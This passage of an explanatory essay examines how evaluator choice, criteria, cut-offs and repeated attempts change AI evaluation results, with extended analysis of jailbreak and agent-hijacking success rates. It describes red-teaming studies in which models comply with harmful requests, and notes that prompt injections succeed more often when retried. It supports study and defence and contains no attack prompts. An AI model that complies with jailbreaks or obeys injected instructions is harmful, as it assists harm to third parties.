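# Subjectivity and human bias in AI evaluation: how the choice of evaluators and metrics changes the results

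## How people judge AI systems and where bias can enter

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations need no human judgment once someone has set them up. For example, a program can compare the system's answer to a sum with the correct one, or run code the system wrote to check that it works. But much of what people want to know about a chatbot can't be checked against an answer key. Someone has to read a summary to decide whether it is good, or read advice about medicines to decide whether it is safe. Companies use these judgments to choose between versions of a model and to train models.

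An evaluator is any person or program that does this work. A tester talks to the system to bring out its behaviour, and a red teamer is a tester who tries to make it fail. A rater, called an "annotator" in many research papers, scores existing outputs. A judge model is a language model that takes the place of a human rater.

In a hypothetical case, a team at a health service has to choose between two health chatbots, A and B, and wants to know which one gives safer answers. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (2024) offers a template for specifying such a question properly: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The team could measure the share (amount) of unsafe (concept) answers (instances) among all the replies that each chatbot gives to adult patients in a month (population). Filling in this template requires several decisions before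 the team hires any raters.

### From an idea of safety to a score

Suppose evaluators have to judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. A tester types, "I take tablets for high blood pressure. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" Chatbot A replies that this is fine for a few days, at the lowest dose, with food. The reply doesn't mention that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, or that it can strain the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure tablets.

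A safety evaluation depends on what the team means by safety. This is its construct, the property it wants to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adopt a framework from political science that separates four things: the loose cluster of meanings around a word, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. They argue that people who build AI tests tend to go straight from the loose meaning to the instrument, skipping the explicit definition. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on judgments that crowdworkers made from a high-level definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and different workers could decide differently.

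The health team can avoid this by writing a criterion, a rule for deciding which answers are unsafe, but two reasonable criteria can lead to different verdicts. If an answer is unsafe when a person who follows it is likely to come to serious harm, the ibuprofen answer probably passes, since most people who take the drug for two days are not seriously harmed. If an answer is unsafe when it omits a warning that a pharmacist would give, the ibuprofen answer fails.

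The choice of tester also mattered. Someone who takes blood pressure tablets would think of this question, but a healthy 25-year-old may ask about hangovers instead and miss the gap in A's knowledge. Chance played a part too, because chatbots vary their wording from one run to the next and A might have included the warning on a second try. The team has to decide whether one answer per question is enough.

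The team next chooses the raters. A pharmacist spots the missing warning at once, but a lay rater may see only a clear and polite reply. Wallach and colleagues discuss this choice for an evaluation of text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists know the linguistic patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to receive such text, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The team must then choose what to ask the raters and what to show them. "Is this answer safe?" and "Could this answer harm someone with high blood pressure?" can draw different replies about the same text. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes or no, or adding a label naming the company that built the chatbot, may also change the replies.

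Last, the team turns the judgments into a number, the metric. If two raters say "safe" and one says "unsafe", the answer counts as safe under a majority rule but unsafe under a rule that counts any objection. Two teams can therefore record opposite verdicts on the same ibuprofen answer without either making a mistake. The team then summarizes the results for all the answers, for instance as the percentage that are unsafe. Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that someone judged to have worked.

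### Error, bias, reliability and validity

Some rating errors are random. One rater skims a long answer and misses its warning, while another remembers a warning from the previous answer and credits it to this one. These errors fall on both sides, so they roughly cancel over many ratings. Bias does not cancel, because it shifts ratings in one direction. If all the raters are young and healthy and none has heard of the ibuprofen problem, any mistakes they make about it will be towards rating an answer as safe.

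Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and random error lowers it. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. A measurement can be highly reliable but have little validity. For example, after grading a hundred answers, raters might fall into the habit of passing any answer that ends with "please consult a doctor". They would agree with each other almost perfectly and give the same marks a week later, but their marks would only measure whether an answer includes a disclaimer.

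In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate hate speech in social media comments using a ten-item questionnaire. On a working scale, a comment should have to be more hateful to receive "strongly agree" than "agree". The answer categories for the dehumanisation, violence and genocide items did not follow this order, so a higher rating did not reliably indicate more of the property being measured. Yet the models showed high agreement on most of the ten items, including the violence item, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem with that item.

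### What a rating is made of

A simple model helps to show which errors go away with more data and which stay. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + remainder

The overall mean is the average score that the intended population of raters would give to all the answers of interest. The item effect is how far one answer lies above or below that mean. The rater effect is one person's stable tendency to score higher or lower than others on the same answers, and by definition it averages zero over the intended population. The remainder is everything else, such as a lapse of attention or one rater's special dislike of one answer.

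Now average over many ratings. The item effects tend to zero if the team drew the answers fairly, and so do the remainders. The average rater effect of the people who did the rating stays exactly where it was. Say the team wants to know how safe ordinary patients find chatbot A on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the true figure is 3.8. It recruits pharmacists, who on average mark half a point lower. Its score will settle at 3.3. If item effects and remainders together have a standard deviation of 1, and each answer gets one rating, then 100 answers give 3.3 with a margin of about 0.2 either way, and 10,000 answers give 3.3 with a margin of about 0.02. The extra 9,900 answers have made the team surer of a number that is half a point off. (Had the team wanted the pharmacists' view, the same arithmetic would count against a pool of patients. A rater effect is a bias only relative to the people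 whose judgment the score should represent.)

The choice of raters matters less if the team only wants to compare A with B and the same people rate both. Suppose patients would give A 3.8 and B 3.5, and the pharmacists score each chatbot 0.5 lower. A then gets 3.3 and B gets 3.0, so A keeps its lead of 0.3. But if the pass mark is 3.5, A would pass with patients and fail with pharmacists. The lead also stays the same only if the pharmacists are equally strict with both chatbots. If they take 0.9 off A because it often names doses, and only 0.2 off B, A drops to 2.9 and B to 3.3, which reverses their order. To account for this, the plain four-part model needs an extra term for how a group of raters responds to a particular system.

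Pools of raters can also differ between systems by accident. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. They used the many-facet Rasch model, which is related to the model above and adds up similar terms to predict the odds that a rater picks one category over the one below it. It also estimates centrality, a rater's habit of staying in the middle of the scale, which brings systems' scores closer together, whereas severity shifts them up or down. T5 had the highest raw average of the models. After the adjustment, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had happened to get severe raters, including one who also tended to stay in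 the middle of the scale.

The new order may not be reliable. Many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also could not fit their model to all the systems together, so they fitted it to each system separately and then lined up the results. The new order therefore depends heavily on the separate scales being comparable. They call the work a proof of concept, and it is stronger evidence that correction can change a ranking than that the corrected ranking is right.

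Differences between raters are sometimes very small. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters scored each attribute of the models' work, and the variance between raters was 0.0014, compared with 2.8027 for the error term. But this variance only measures how the three raters differed from each other. If all three were half a point stricter than the population they were meant to represent, it would be just as small.

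The same logic applies to judge models, with more sources of variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses generalisability theory, an older method widely used in language testing, to split the variance in a judge model's ratings into parts due to the prompt's wording, the choice of model and the run.

### How much raters agree

Most studies do not fit a model of this kind. They report an agreement statistic, a single number for how consistently the raters scored.

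The obvious candidate is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, and it flatters them. McHugh, in an introduction to the subject for medical researchers, traces the objection to the statistician Jacob Cohen: people who do not know the right answer and guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

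In a hypothetical example, two raters label the same 100 answers from chatbot A as safe or unsafe. Both call 10 of them unsafe and 75 safe. The first rater alone calls another 5 unsafe, and the second alone another 10. They agree on 85 answers, so observed agreement is 0.85. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance. The first rater said "unsafe" 15 times in all and the second 20 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "unsafe" on 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the answers and "safe" on 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so expected agreement is 0.71. Kappa divides the agreement they reached beyond chance (0.85 − 0.71 = 0.14) by the most they could have reached (1 − 0.71 = 0.29), which gives about 0.48.

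The two raters' raw agreement is 85%, but they agree much less often on which answers are unsafe, and those are the cases that matter. Of the 25 answers that at least one rater called unsafe, both called only 10 unsafe. The raters also differ on A's rate of unsafe answers, which is 15% according to one and 20% according to the other.

Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on how common each verdict is. If the raters have the same 15 disagreements but agree on 45 unsafe answers and 40 safe ones, expected agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.70, even though they disagree just as often. For this reason, the customary labels for kappa values are not very reliable. On one popular scale, 0.48 is "moderate", while under a stricter convention, any conclusion based on a value below 0.67 is discounted. Both cut-offs are based on their inventors' experience.

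Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to numerical and ordered scales as well as categories, and to data with missing ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings and splits their variance into real differences between the outputs and error (*Metric Match*, 2026). A negative value of any of these statistics means that raters agreed less than they would by chance, either because the sample is small or because they disagree systematically, as when one rater treats 1 as the safest score and the other treats it as the least safe.

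*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reserves Cohen's kappa for two fixed raters who sort every item into unordered categories, and recommends alpha for three or more judge models that score on a scale from 1 to 5. Readers of an ICC also need to know whether it describes one rater or the average of several. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the ICC was only 0.49 to 0.55 for single human ratings but acceptable for averaged ratings. That study's ICC measures consistency, so it ignores constant differences between raters, such as one rater scoring every answer a point lower than another.

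Agreement statistics cannot detect a bias that all the raters share. For example, pharmacists who all mark half a point too low may still agree closely with each other.

### Two views of disagreement

Suppose the two raters now review the 15 answers they disagreed on. In some cases, one of them notices that they misread a dose and changes the mark. In others, rereading the answer doesn't resolve the disagreement. For example, one answer explains how to come off an antidepressant gradually without telling the user to see a doctor first. The first rater thinks no chatbot should do that, while the second thinks people will stop taking the drug anyway and are better off knowing how.

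For a long time, the builders of AI datasets treated all disagreement between annotators as error. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe how researchers assumed one correct label per example, measured quality by agreement, and responded to disagreement with more training and longer guidelines. Often more than 90 percent of the examples had only one annotator each. Most of this is sensible when there is a fact to get right, such as the maximum dose of a drug.

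Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement between annotators is often information. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. The workers agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over another, which said that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. The split was reasonable because this sentence only implies that antibiotics treat the disease. Longer guidelines would have removed it, but Aroyo and Welty found that such guidelines raise agreement without raising quality. Under one set, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to get away from the nation's capital was read as placing her in the capital.

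Disagreement over those ambiguous sentences is quite different from disagreement over what a chatbot may say. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly for an approach they call perspectivism. The weak version collects many judgments on each item and then reduces them to one label. The strong version keeps all the judgments through training and testing, so that the majority's opinion is not treated as fact. They acknowledge that this requires more raters and leaves no single truth to score a system against. They extend the argument to medicine, where they cite kappas of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for spotting ischemia in recordings of brain activity. These figures are weaker evidence than the rest of their case, since a low kappa among pathologists may just mean that the slides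 are hard to read. They also list rater error among the causes of disagreement, and leave open whether anyone can separate subjectivity from error at all.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, add that a criterion may allow several valid readings, so that the same rater would accept either mark. Two raters may then give different marks without disagreeing, because the form made each of them pick one.

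How the health team should handle the rater effect depends on which view it takes. For doses, it should correct the mistakes and record one verdict. For the antidepressant answer, it is better to report what share of raters object and who they are.

That requires some way to tell the cases apart, and the best clue is whether a disagreement repeats, because lapses of attention do not follow a pattern. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of trained assessors who judge whether documents are relevant to a search. The topic and the document predict where they will disagree, and the disagreement persists after further assessment. To filter out careless work, Aroyo and Welty flagged workers who consistently disagreed with both the crowd and every other individual, and they report that their measures were over 90 percent effective at finding low-quality workers.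 But under this rule, the only member of a minority in a small pool may look much like a careless worker. Having few raters also makes it harder to tell whether a disagreement is real. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that it cannot distinguish real differences of threshold from noise. In a two-to-one vote on the antidepressant answer, the dissenting rater could have a considered objection or could have skimmed the answer.

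## Defining what counts as success and how it is counted

The two raters who disagreed about the antidepressant answer worked for the same team, so they could compare their reasons. People who read a published attack success rate usually can't do that. They learn that an attack worked on, say, 40% of attempts, and have to guess what counted as working. Most of these rates concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that a red teamer writes to get a system to do something it would normally refuse.

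Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran into this problem when they tried out published attacks for a new industry test and could not always reproduce the original rates. Part of the reason, they write, is that researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some count any reply that does not openly refuse. Others require a serious attempt to answer, and others again require a reply that achieves the harmful aim of the request. (Some of the attacks were also several years old, and newer models may resist them better.)

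*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions and then supplied a sauce recipe. A researcher who counts non-refusals would record this as a successful attack, but one who counts useful help would record it as a failure.

### Borrowed definitions

Wan and colleagues wanted to know where researchers get their definitions. In June 2025 they searched the proceedings of major conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, and kept 76 papers that red-team text-based language models. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate. Only five develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. Another 23 take a definition from earlier work, and 18 leave the question to the model that does the judging. (Some papers combine approaches.)

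In many of these papers, then, the scoring tool determines what counts as success. Thirty-nine papers used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. Thirty-five used judge models, 14 searched the replies for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and 13 used human raters. These tools define harm quite differently. One judge prompt is little more than a request for a harm rating from 1 to 5, while another excludes answers that are vague or very short, or that merely discuss the harmful behaviour.

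Borrowing a definition is reasonable, and results would be easier to compare if everyone borrowed the same one. But a team that borrows a tool without reading its rules can't tell whether those rules suit its question. It is less clear how common this is outside the 76 papers, because the search left out company reports and jailbreak research that doesn't use the term "red teaming".

### One set of answers, eight evaluators

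Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by judging the same answers with different evaluators. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the list reused most often by the papers in their review, and ran two attacks against two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first attack produced 1,040 responses, which one author labelled by hand. Eight evaluators then judged the same responses. They were a search for 37 refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four judge prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

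| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Kappa with human labels | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-phrase search | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
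| Judge model, scale of 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| Judge model, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| Judge model, scale of 0–10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| Judge model, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight evaluators agreed on most responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human rater found.

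The table also shows that an evaluator can look accurate overall and still misidentify many successes. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human rater on 92% of the responses, because nearly all of them were obvious failures, but it found only 13 of the 48 successes. The judge model with the 1–5 scale matched the human rater's overall success rate for the two models exactly, at 4.6%, because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out. A third of the responses it counted as successes were failures according to the human rater.

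Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm. When someone asked for a fake news story, Llama-3 wrote an absurd tale of pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as a parody that would misinform nobody. Other disagreements look like mistakes. OpenAI Moderation scores only the response, not the request, and it flagged refusals just because they mentioned bombs.

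The cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a success, can matter as much as the choice of judge. On a 1–5 scale, Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as successes and got a success rate of 4.6%. When they counted only the top score, as some papers do, the same scores gave a rate of 1.3%, and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. On a 0–10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across different cut-offs, because most scores were at one end or the other. A team can check how much its cut-off is likely to matter by plotting its scores before reporting a rate.

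Two evaluators ranked the two models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2's rate at 4.4% and Llama-3's at 1.9%, largely because it missed 14 of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation put Llama-2 at 3.5% and Llama-3 at 7.7%, largely because it flagged 32 of Llama-3's refusals. The human labels show almost no difference between the models. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant, and that evaluator agreed least with the human rater. A significance test accounts for chance variation but doesn't correct for an evaluator that treats two models differently.

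The human labels are also seriously limited because they all come from one author. That author wrote the criterion after a pilot round, fixed it before the main labelling and did not see the evaluators' verdicts. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it offered steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news or insults, it had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. Another rater might draw these lines elsewhere, which would change every kappa in the table. Wan and colleagues also point out that a rater who can program may recognise working code but accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. The spread from 1.9% to 7.7% doesn't depend on the human labels, so these problems don't affect it.

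The gap grows when an attack makes a model produce strange text. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 AdvBench requests. One family of attacks, which relies on translation, succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a search for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a judge model with detailed scoring instructions. Its rank among the eight attacks fell from first to last. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or providing any help.

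The evaluators do not differ simply in how strict they are. A third evaluator, a classifier, gave the translation attacks a success rate of 62.7% but gave a different attack 0%, while the judge model gave that same attack 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which evaluator was right, though the 31 translations make the figure of 96.0% hard to defend.

### What a success rate estimates

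Two success rates can differ because the systems differ or because the researchers measured different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for telling these cases apart. It applies to red teaming the four levels that Wallach and colleagues took from political science. The first is the "background concept", a loose idea such as safety, and the second is the "systematised concept", its explicit definition. The third is the instrument, such as a list of harmful requests together with a judge model, and the fourth is the measurement, which here is the success rate.

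For a jailbreak test, the explicit definition has to cover what counts as harm, which requests matter, what the attacker knows and can do, and how several tries at one request combine into a single result. Once a team has settled all this, there is a true rate, which the percentage in its report estimates. For the health team, that rate might be the chance that a patient who asks about a medicine, and rephrases the question up to twice, receives at least one answer that omits a warning a pharmacist would give.

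Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two reported rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the true rates behind them are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that the reported rates are good estimates of those true rates. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. This comparison is incoherent, so it can't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part and however carefully the researchers recorded the deaths. If the researchers used three years for both drugs but lost track of many deaths in one group, the comparison would be coherent but invalid.

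Using the same procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison. If developers have trained the latest version of a model on a benchmark's questions, running that benchmark on the old and new versions no longer compares their abilities. A valid comparison can also use different procedures. To compare toxic language in English and French, a team needs a single definition of toxicity but a separate instrument for each language.

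Poorly chosen test requests can make a success rate misleading. An earlier jailbreak study used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, 31% to 52% of them already counted as successes, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models did things the company prohibits.

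### Counting attempts

Suppose that a single try at a harmful request succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. This gives the chance of at least one success:

chance of success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% with 50 tries and 98% with 392. The system is equally safe in each case, and the rates differ only because success is counted differently.

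The inventors of one attack reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a well-known rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the inventors had counted successes differently for the two attacks. For the new attack, the inventors drew 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), had a scoring program pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that response passed. They drew only one response per request for the rival. A request that works once in a hundred tries would nearly always count as a success for the new attack and hardly ever for the rival, so the two percentages can't show which attack is better.

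Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses under each setting. On the larger of the two chat models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost every setting, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's output more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

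They also tried repeating the requests without any attack. They sent the 160 requests from the earlier study to a small Llama 2 model, drew 50 responses to each at a very random setting, and found at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best attack in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the attack's apparent power came from the number of tries. Attacks should therefore be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of tries.

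Repeating requests matters for safety as well as for fair comparison, because a model that refuses once may still comply later. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests once, unmodified, no evaluator counted a success. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge model counted at least one success on half of them, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. The search for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as success.

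Using the formula to turn a single-try rate into a rate for many tries usually gives too high a figure, because the formula applies to one request with a fixed p, whereas published rates are averages over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose half the requests have a p of 0.02 and the other half have a p of 0. The average p is 0.01, so the formula gives a success rate of 98% after 392 tries per request, but the actual rate would be about 50%.

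Published figures show the same pattern. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in data that an AI agent would read. The average success rate over five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. For an older Anthropic model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack of this kind succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The most likely explanation is that attacks on some targets almost never succeed. Because the formula can overestimate the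 rate for 100 attempts, a team that wants that rate has to measure it by running 100 attempts.

The right number of attempts to test depends on who is using the system. An attacker who can easily retry will do so, which is why CAISI considers repeated attempts more realistic in such cases. A patient with a headache will probably ask once or twice. Companies have no common practice. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 reports one benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's April 2026 document for GPT-5.5 gives a single score.

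Changing how many responses an attack may use per request can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the same model. The first led by 64% to 32% when it had up to 25 responses per request and the second had one. When both had up to five, the second led by 66% to 16%. In that comparison, the first attack also ran one search instead of five separate ones, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

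### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Even when two teams count in the same way, errors in judging can produce a difference between systems that isn't there. Let a be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the evaluator counts, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it counts by mistake. The rate that the evaluator reports will on average be:

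expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two equally unsafe systems. Suppose the health team's two chatbots are such a pair, and each gives 100 answers, 50 of them unsafe (a = 0.5). With chatbot A, the judge model catches 38 of the 50 unsafe answers (a TPR of 0.76) and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 safe ones (an FPR of 0.16), which gives A a measured unsafe rate of 46%. With chatbot B, it catches 45 unsafe answers (0.90) and wrongly flags 15 safe ones (0.30), which gives B a rate of 60%. The judge model classifies 80 of the 100 answers correctly for both chatbots. A team that checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong and would conclude from the 14-point gap that A is safer.

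Such errors occurred in a study of one attack, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues. Both of the study's judges often mistook a particular safe way that Claude 2.1 responded for harm, a mistake that was rare with other models. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet according to a judge built on ChatGPT.

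If a team knows the error rates, it can run the formula backwards:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For chatbot A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for chatbot B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5, the true rate. But the correction works only if the team measured the errors on the same kind of answers it wants to correct.

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues checked their group of judge models against human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With these error rates, the formula gives an expected rate of at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe system. Yet the benchmark's overall rates were 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, so the error rates from the check can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. Perhaps the responses in the check were harder to judge, since they came from only 15 requests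 and ten attacks. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and note that errors may vary between systems and attacks.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts, as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an evaluator that wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes would, over 50 independent tries, report a success on 39.5% of requests even if no attack ever worked. So a team that plans to count the best of 50 responses should test its evaluator on sets of 50, because testing it on single responses will make it look far more reliable than it is.

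### Settling the rules before the test

Before the health team collects any answers, it should write down its criterion, the unit it will count, the cut-off and the number of attempts. It might write: "An answer is unsafe if it omits a warning that a pharmacist would give to someone with the condition the user mentions. We count questions. We treat an answer as unsafe if at least two of three raters judge it unsafe. Each chatbot answers each question three times and fails the question if any of those answers is unsafe." Another team could then understand what the resulting percentage means, even if it disagreed with all of these choices.

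The MLCommons standard is a useful model for defining the criterion because it separates the description of a response from the verdict. Raters give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it provides. Rules in a separate document convert the scores into a verdict. In most categories, a 2 on either scale is a violation. If the organisers later change the threshold, they can apply the new rule to the old scores. In a trial with nine reviewers and 40 responses, agreement was 0.88 on the verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scores, so reviewers can agree on a verdict while reading the same response quite differently.

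Some evidence suggests that breaking a judgment into parts helps automated evaluators too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled responses, using the same judge model wherever an evaluator needed one. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions, did best on both sets, matching the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the second set, about a third of the responses it classified as successful were failures according to the human labels. Breaking up the judgment can't be the whole explanation, though, because JailbreakRadar uses three criteria and also did badly, while HarmBench's classifier gives one verdict and did well. JADES may also have had an advantage on the first set, which comes from the same paper as JADES.

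The unit of counting deserves as much care. In a competition organised by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 red teamers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models, and Dziemian (2026) reports that none of the models was immune. If the unit is the model, the failure rate is 100%, however few of the attempts worked. Long conversations are harder to count. As *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, a model may refuse the final request after it has already given away useful information, and the criterion has to specify whether that counts as a success. An average can also combine outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. CAISI's figure of 57% covered both sending an innocuous email to a stranger and running a malicious program, which is a good reason to report each task separately as well.

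Evaluators should set the cut-off for success before seeing the results, so that they can't choose one that favours a particular system. Mu's comparison depended on where the cut-off was set, because the first set of responses had a "partially successful" category, which Mu counted as success. Evaluators can also report the success rate at neighbouring cut-offs without further scoring. Every system and every unmodified baseline should get the same number of attempts. Where retries are realistic, Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts.

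Finally, the team should check whether its conclusion holds under a second criterion that a reasonable person could defend. For example, it could judge the same answers again and count only those that would probably cause serious harm. If chatbot A is safer under both criteria, the choice of criterion doesn't matter for the purchase. If the order changes, the team has to decide which kind of failure worries it more, and its report should give both results. A reversal under a search for refusal phrases is no reason for doubt, because that rule would count the sauce recipe as a successful attack. Requiring several judges to agree isn't neutral, because it is just a stricter criterion. In *MT-JailBench*, requiring all three judges to see a success lowered the reported rates, most of all for attacks whose creators had used lenient judges.

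Wan and colleagues' comparison of two attacks passes this check. The second attack beat the first by at least 58 percentage points under all eight evaluators and on both models, so anyone choosing between those criteria would conclude that the second is stronger. Their comparison of the two models under the first attack fails the check, because the data are not enough to tell which model resists it better.

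## Checking that a precise metric measures the right thing

Suppose the health team is tired of arguing about borderline answers, so it has a program count an answer to the ibuprofen question as safe if it contains the word "kidney". The result will be the same whoever runs the program. But the program fails an answer that recommends paracetamol instead without mentioning kidneys, and passes one that says ibuprofen can't affect the kidneys. The rule is perfectly reliable but has little validity. It also still depends on human judgment, because someone had to choose the word.

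Professional benchmarks are designed far more carefully than this, but the most widely used tests of AI programming still made both kinds of mistake.

### Tests that reject correct code

For each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, a model gets a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and has to change the code to solve it. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some check that the change solves the problem, others that it breaks nothing else, and the changed code has to pass them all. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. AI companies adopted this set, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure of progress.

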